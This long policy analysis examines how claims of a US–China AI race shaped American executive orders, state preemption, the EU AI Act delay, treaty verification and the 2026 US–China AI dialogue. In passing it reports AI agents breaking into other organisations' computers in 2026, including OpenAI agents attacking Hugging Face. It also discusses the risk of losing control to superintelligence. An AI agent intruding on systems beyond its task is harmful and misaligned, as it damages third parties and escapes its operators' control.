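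The December order says early on that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that its companies must be free to innovate in order to win. It then claims that states create a patchwork of rules, force ideological bias into AI models, and regulate beyond their borders. Someone who believed those claims would want to limit state laws even without a race. The race with China therefore looks like an added justification, though it may have made the order seem more urgent.

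The best evidence that the claim can be decisive comes from May 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced that it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of the danger to cybersecurity. The administration had opposed limits on AI developers, citing competition with China, but ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that members of the administration then began to say some regulation might be wise. They prepared an order creating a voluntary process for the government to review frontier models before release.

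On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an AI executive order about three hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Lawfare). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that companies might have shared a model with the government for up to 90 days before release. Ninety days is about half of a six-month lead, so his concern had some basis. But the process was voluntary, and leading developers were already letting a federal centre test their models.

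Axios also reports that technology companies broadly supported testing, while Fortune (2026) says that technology billionaires played a key role in lobbying Trump not to sign. Both can be true, because opinions in the industry differ. It is harder to know whether concern about China persuaded Trump or was only the reason he gave afterwards, since someone who dislikes regulation for other reasons would find it a convenient explanation.

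The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after calling off the ceremony. If the race claim was decisive in May, it delayed the order only briefly, although the objections may also have affected the final order's contents.

The accord of September 2026 followed a similar course. The summer's AI break-ins had increased pressure for safeguards. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as still saying in mid-September, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and calls for an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

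The race claim didn't stop Trump from adopting safeguards in either case, but it may explain why he chose voluntary ones. A president who thinks the country is in a race has a reason to prefer promises that companies can drop if they fall behind. But he may also have chosen voluntary safeguards because companies like them, or because he could agree to an accord without waiting for Congress. Evidence that he considered a binding rule and rejected it because of the race would be needed to show that competition with China was decisive.

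### Europe's delay

The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose employees or decide who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a law that came into force in July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

The European Commission's plan of April 2025, which Abiri cites, commits the EU to becoming a global leader in AI and emphasises competitiveness. But European companies compete with American ones at least as much as with Chinese ones, so this isn't quite the race that Washington describes. The delay also had a practical reason, since the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. A government might have postponed the duties for that reason alone. Worry about falling behind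 probably made the delay easier to accept, and may have made it longer.

### The cost of fifty sets of rules

Supporters of a single national policy have an argument that doesn't depend on China. An AI developer usually offers the same model throughout the country, so it has to comply with every state's laws or withdraw from some states. If one state has much stricter rules, the developer may follow them nationwide. A law passed in California can then change what people in Ohio can buy, even though Ohioans can't vote for California's legislature.

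Vance's point that rules weigh most heavily on small companies also applies to differing state laws. Suppose complying with one state's AI law costs any company $200,000 in legal fees and paperwork, regardless of its size. Complying with twenty different laws would cost $4 million, which is 40 percent of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million and 0.04 percent for a company that earns $10 billion. In TechNet's June 2025 poll of 2,056 registered voters, 69 percent agreed that a patchwork of state laws would entrench large developers and make it harder for small ones to compete (TechNet).

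The cost is real, but its size depends on which laws the states pass. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would not apply to the start-up in the example. Complying with two nearly identical state laws also costs much less than twice as much as complying with one, and New York moved its law closer to California's. The argument is stronger against the many narrower state laws on hiring, chatbots and other uses of AI, which define their terms differently and can apply to quite small companies.

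Polls on this subject give very different results depending on the alternative offered. TechNet reported that 76 percent of voters preferred a single national policy. A year later, the AI Policy Institute found that only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) shows that its poll primed voters somewhat, first asking how concerning it was that adversaries like China "could be winning the race" and then whether a national standard was important "so that America can set standards for the rest of the world".

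The two results are compatible for the half of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll who wanted states to regulate until Congress passes a federal law. These voters can prefer one national policy and still oppose a ban on state laws while there is no national policy to replace them. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked most state AI regulation for ten years without putting a national policy in its place.

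Lobbyists often combine the argument against a patchwork of state laws with the claim that the US is in a race with China. The head of the American Edge Project has said that uncoordinated state laws would slow innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". But the patchwork argument supports having a single set of rules and has no bearing on how strict they should be. A company that objects only to the cost of following fifty different laws should be willing to accept a strict federal one, so its response to such a bill would be better evidence of its motives than its advertisements about China.

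## How race claims affect the willingness to accept international limits

A government that fears losing a race may resist an international limit because it tends to expect the limit to slow it more than its rival. It may do so even though a domestic safety rule would slow only the country that adopts it, while an international limit would slow both.

### Why both sides expect to lose

Suppose a treaty requires three months of testing before the release of any frontier model. If both countries comply, the gap between them stays the same. But American officials may expect journalists, courts and whistleblowers to hold American companies to the full three months while Chinese regulators quietly let their own companies through after one, so that the United States loses two months. Chinese officials may expect Washington to exempt anything it can call a military project, so that China loses two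 months. These forecasts can't both be right, because the two countries can't both fall behind each other. But each government acts on its own forecast, so neither signs.

Race framing makes those two months matter more, because a government that believes first place brings lasting dominance can hardly accept any loss. A government in an ordinary competition might accept a small loss in return for fewer accidents.

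A limit can also affect the two countries unequally even when everyone obeys it. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 100,000 chips, when American developers would have used 300,000 and Chinese developers 80,000. Only the Americans have to change their plans. If the treaty instead bans models more capable than today's best, the United States keeps its lead and China gives up its chance to catch up.

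Chinese officials seem to fear something like that ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who said Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". At talks in Switzerland in 2024, according to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. China had some reason for suspicion, since Washington had aimed its toughest AI limits at it. But the delegates may also have sincerely thought the concerns were almost theoretical, because most of China's influential policy advisers still doubted in 2025 that AGI was close.

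The size of the American lead in AI affects the two governments differently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more leeway to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But that confidence doesn't reliably lead him to support safety measures. In May 2026 he gave the American lead as his reason for not signing an order on testing AI models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation.

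### Bletchley and the G7

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate, but accepted no binding duties. Two days earlier, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Abiri argues that the logic of the race has reduced international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle", and he gives both documents as examples.

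Both outcomes have simpler explanations. Bletchley was the first summit of its kind, and governments had no agreed safety tests to write into a treaty even if they had wanted one. The G7 has no power to make law, so it usually produces voluntary commitments. China isn't a member, and some G7 governments may have refused to bind their companies while Chinese companies faced no such limits. Showing this would take evidence from the negotiations, since the G7 would probably have produced a voluntary code anyway.

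On the day the G7 published its code, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. So the US government was willing to regulate its own companies in 2023, when its officials already believed they were in a race with China.

In September 2024 the United States, Britain and the EU also signed a binding AI convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The convention excludes national defence, lets governments exempt national security work, and gives them considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies. This fits a weaker version of Abiri's claim, in which governments accept binding rules except in areas where they think they are racing. But the defence exclusion may not reflect the race, because the Council's statute keeps defence out of all its work.

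His claim fits the Paris summit of February 2025 better. China signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. In his speech there, Vance presented safety rules as a threat to American leadership. But the statement wasn't binding, so fear of unequal compliance can't fully explain why the United States rejected it. The Trump administration also objects to international regulation in general, which Trump calls "globalist", and would probably object even if China had no AI industry.

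### What each kind of restraint requires

Some restraint, such as keeping test agents off the internet, benefits a country whatever its rival does. It requires only a laboratory that sees the restraint is in its own interest, or a government willing to enforce it.

Some restraint is worthwhile only while the rival reciprocates. Each side must be able to see what the other is doing and to resume quickly if the other stops cooperating. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from November 1958 without a treaty, partly because each could detect the other's larger explosions. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it had prepared in advance.

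The closest equivalent for AI may be a promise not to publish the parameters of models that could help someone build a biological weapon. If a country broke this promise, the breach would be public, and its rival could respond the same week. But the rival couldn't recall the published model, so the promise would protect people only while both sides kept it.

A promise not to train a dangerous model is harder to rely on, because training happens inside a building, where other countries can't easily see it. The countries need a verified agreement, with a clear definition of what it forbids, a way to detect violations in time, and a response that makes cheating unattractive. The nuclear powers reached only a partial agreement of this kind. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because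 they couldn't agree on inspections.

### Whether anyone could check

Katzke and Futerman think states could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence. They give two conditions under which verification has worked in the past, and say that a superintelligence project would meet both:

1. Inspectors can easily distinguish the project from civilian AI.
2. The project is not integrated with the country's economy.

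If the forbidden project looks like ordinary work, inspectors have to search everything. If it is also used throughout the economy, the search exposes trade secrets and perhaps military ones, so governments won't allow the search. Limits on missile silos are fairly easy to verify because silos look like little else and no civilian business depends on them.

Whether superintelligence would be such a case depends on who builds it. A secret government project at an isolated site might meet both conditions. But the American developers closest to building superintelligence are companies that sell their models to millions of customers, and a data centre can train a new model one month and serve those customers the next. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a project capable of producing a decisive weapon would be enormous, which is also why they doubt that a state could keep it secret. Their case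 for verification therefore depends heavily on the project's size.

Better algorithms could make international limits harder to verify. According to Abiri, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell by about 90 percent in two years. If the hardware needed for a dangerous model fell as fast, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. The number of chips needed would probably fall more slowly, because some of the savings came from cheaper chips rather than better methods, but inspectors would still have to watch more and smaller sites every year.

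More efficient algorithms may also leave inspectors less time to catch a cheat. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project takes six months, they have a 74 percent chance of finding it before it is finished. If more efficient algorithms shorten it to two months, their chance falls to 36 percent.

The objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary one. The first superintelligence will probably need a great deal of hardware, because nobody will yet have found a way to build it with less. An agreement could therefore hold for some years and give researchers time for safety work, though it would need lower chip thresholds and more intrusive inspections over time. The checks also don't have to be perfect if Katzke and Futerman are right that states need only a little trust to hold back.

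### The calls to slow down in 2026

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had appeared in July. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes the essay's three steps:

1. AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them.
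2. The industry coordinates the pace of progress.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

Each step is harder than the one before. Anthropic made its commitment on evaluators without waiting for anyone else, so it can exercise that restraint alone. Coordination depends on what the other companies do, and an agreement among competitors to slow down could also run into antitrust law. Global cooperation has to include China, and any limits on training would need some means of verification.

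Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". A year and a half earlier, OpenAI had mentioned China in every proposal it sent to the White House. OpenAI could keep Altman's promise without any action by the Chinese government, because it only had to match an American rival.

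ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's delay of a model as evidence that a company can be careful by itself. Voluntary caution works for dangers a company already has reason to avoid, but not for those that fall mostly on other people. In August he had called for slowing "geopolitical rivals", which would limit China rather than Meta.

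Only Trump's reply invoked competition with China. He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the United States was leading China and would continue to. He used the race to reject a slower pace, yet within about two weeks he had agreed to a dialogue with Beijing and signed the voluntary White House accord. The race claim evidently did not keep him from accepting measures that do little to slow American developers.

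On November 22, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as they are. As head of Scale AI, Wang had told Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI. The passages VOA quotes from the new essay discuss losing control to machines and don't mention losing to China. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The United States could adopt a ban without China's agreement, but that would not settle what Chinese companies did next, as a verified agreement is supposed to.

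### The US–China dialogue

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue talking to China about AI, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model changed that in spring 2026, and at the Beijing summit in May the two governments agreed to start a dialogue.

The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Later that month, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to the incident channel and to another exchange by November.

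The two official accounts of the summit are nearly the same, except that Beijing calls the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue" and Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments' later remarks differ more. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, and described dialogue with Washington as part of a relationship based on respect, fairness and equality (full statement in Xinhua, 28 September 2026). Trump opposes global regulation, and Bessent presents the talks as something the United States can do while staying ahead.

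The agreement left most practical questions open. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, points out that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share. These details matter because an AI agent that accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company may look exactly like an American attack. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that each government would first need its own system requiring companies to report serious incidents. An American president who wants a useful channel to Beijing therefore has a reason to impose that requirement on American companies.

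*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, suggests an agenda for the US–China AI dialogue in November. The two governments would agree on what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to. These reporting duties would go well beyond anything the governments have announced. They would also bring more countries into the discussion. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first while Washington was slow.

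The United Daily News reports that the US and China set the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November. The session had not yet taken place when Abiri published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, so it is unclear whether it went ahead on schedule. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but at a leaders' meeting that was not part of the dialogue. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

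Trump told reporters that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. The limit he stated on regulation was financial, which is another reason not to attribute every refusal of international limits to fear of China.

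Bessent said the administration reconciles these positions by treating human involvement in major military operations as having "nothing to do with competition". That is doubtful, though it makes the limit easier to accept. An army that waits for a human decision may act more slowly than one that doesn't. If either government comes to believe this, it will have a reason to cheat, and the understanding includes no way to check compliance.

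Abiri welcomes the dialogue as a good first step. He wants the next step to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He says an idea that has become US policy stands in the way. Bessent's plan to exchange methods of testing models before release comes fairly close to what Abiri wants, but exchanging methods is much easier than requiring developers to use them. A shared requirement would also change more for American companies, since Chinese ones already face a review before public release. Opponents in Washington could object that this is unequal, though supporters could reply that it would remove an advantage America has now.

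### Replacing the race framing

Critics have proposed other ways to describe AI that might make limits easier to accept. Abiri cites two law articles, one by Tiffany Li and the other by Kimberly Houser and Anjanette Raymond, that call for international collaboration to replace the race as the main story. Most such proposals present AI as a shared threat, turn the rivalry into a contest over safety, or confine cooperation to safety research.

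Officials have already appealed to a shared threat. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that in May Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. By November he was saying that any AI attack Americans see comes from Chinese models. Taken literally, this was false, since OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, but it shows how easily officials can blame a rival for a shared threat. If criminals use a Chinese open-weight model, Washington can blame either the criminals or China.

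In a contest over safety, the rivals would still compete, but to build safer systems. This could work where a system's failures hurt its customers, because they then have a reason to choose the safer supplier. A hospital will pay for a model that doesn't leak its patients' records, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Competition would therefore neglect many of the harms that international limits are meant to prevent.

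Cooperation on safety research requires the least of either country. Neither has to slow down, and a government that shares a testing method doesn't need to inspect anything in return. Such cooperation therefore can't stop a race, though it could make the winner's system less dangerous.

The case for talks can also keep the race framing. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue that discussing AI safety gives Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade an American who cares only about winning, but it would also give a Chinese official who already suspects a trap a good reason to say as little as possible.

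The main criticism of all these replacements is that they understate real conflicts of interest. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls, and two Chinese ministries objected. The White House has accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, while Beijing has blocked Meta from buying an AI company founded in China. Taiwan remains in dispute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to act faster than its adversaries, and the Pentagon wants the same. New language will not settle these conflicts, and a government that thought otherwise might sign an agreement its rival meant to break.

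The criticism gives strong reason to doubt that a better framing will end the rivalry, but much less reason to doubt that the two countries could reach a narrow agreement on a particular danger. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while they were still adversaries. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests discussing chip exports in separate meetings so that they don't disrupt talks on AI risks. That would be sensible, though difficult when the same officials handle both under the trade consultations.

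A narrow agreement needs to address a specific danger, and the governments have not yet described one in much detail for military AI. Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and he wants more developed "before paying a terrible price". American and Chinese officers could each write such scenarios without revealing how their own systems work, and then compare them.
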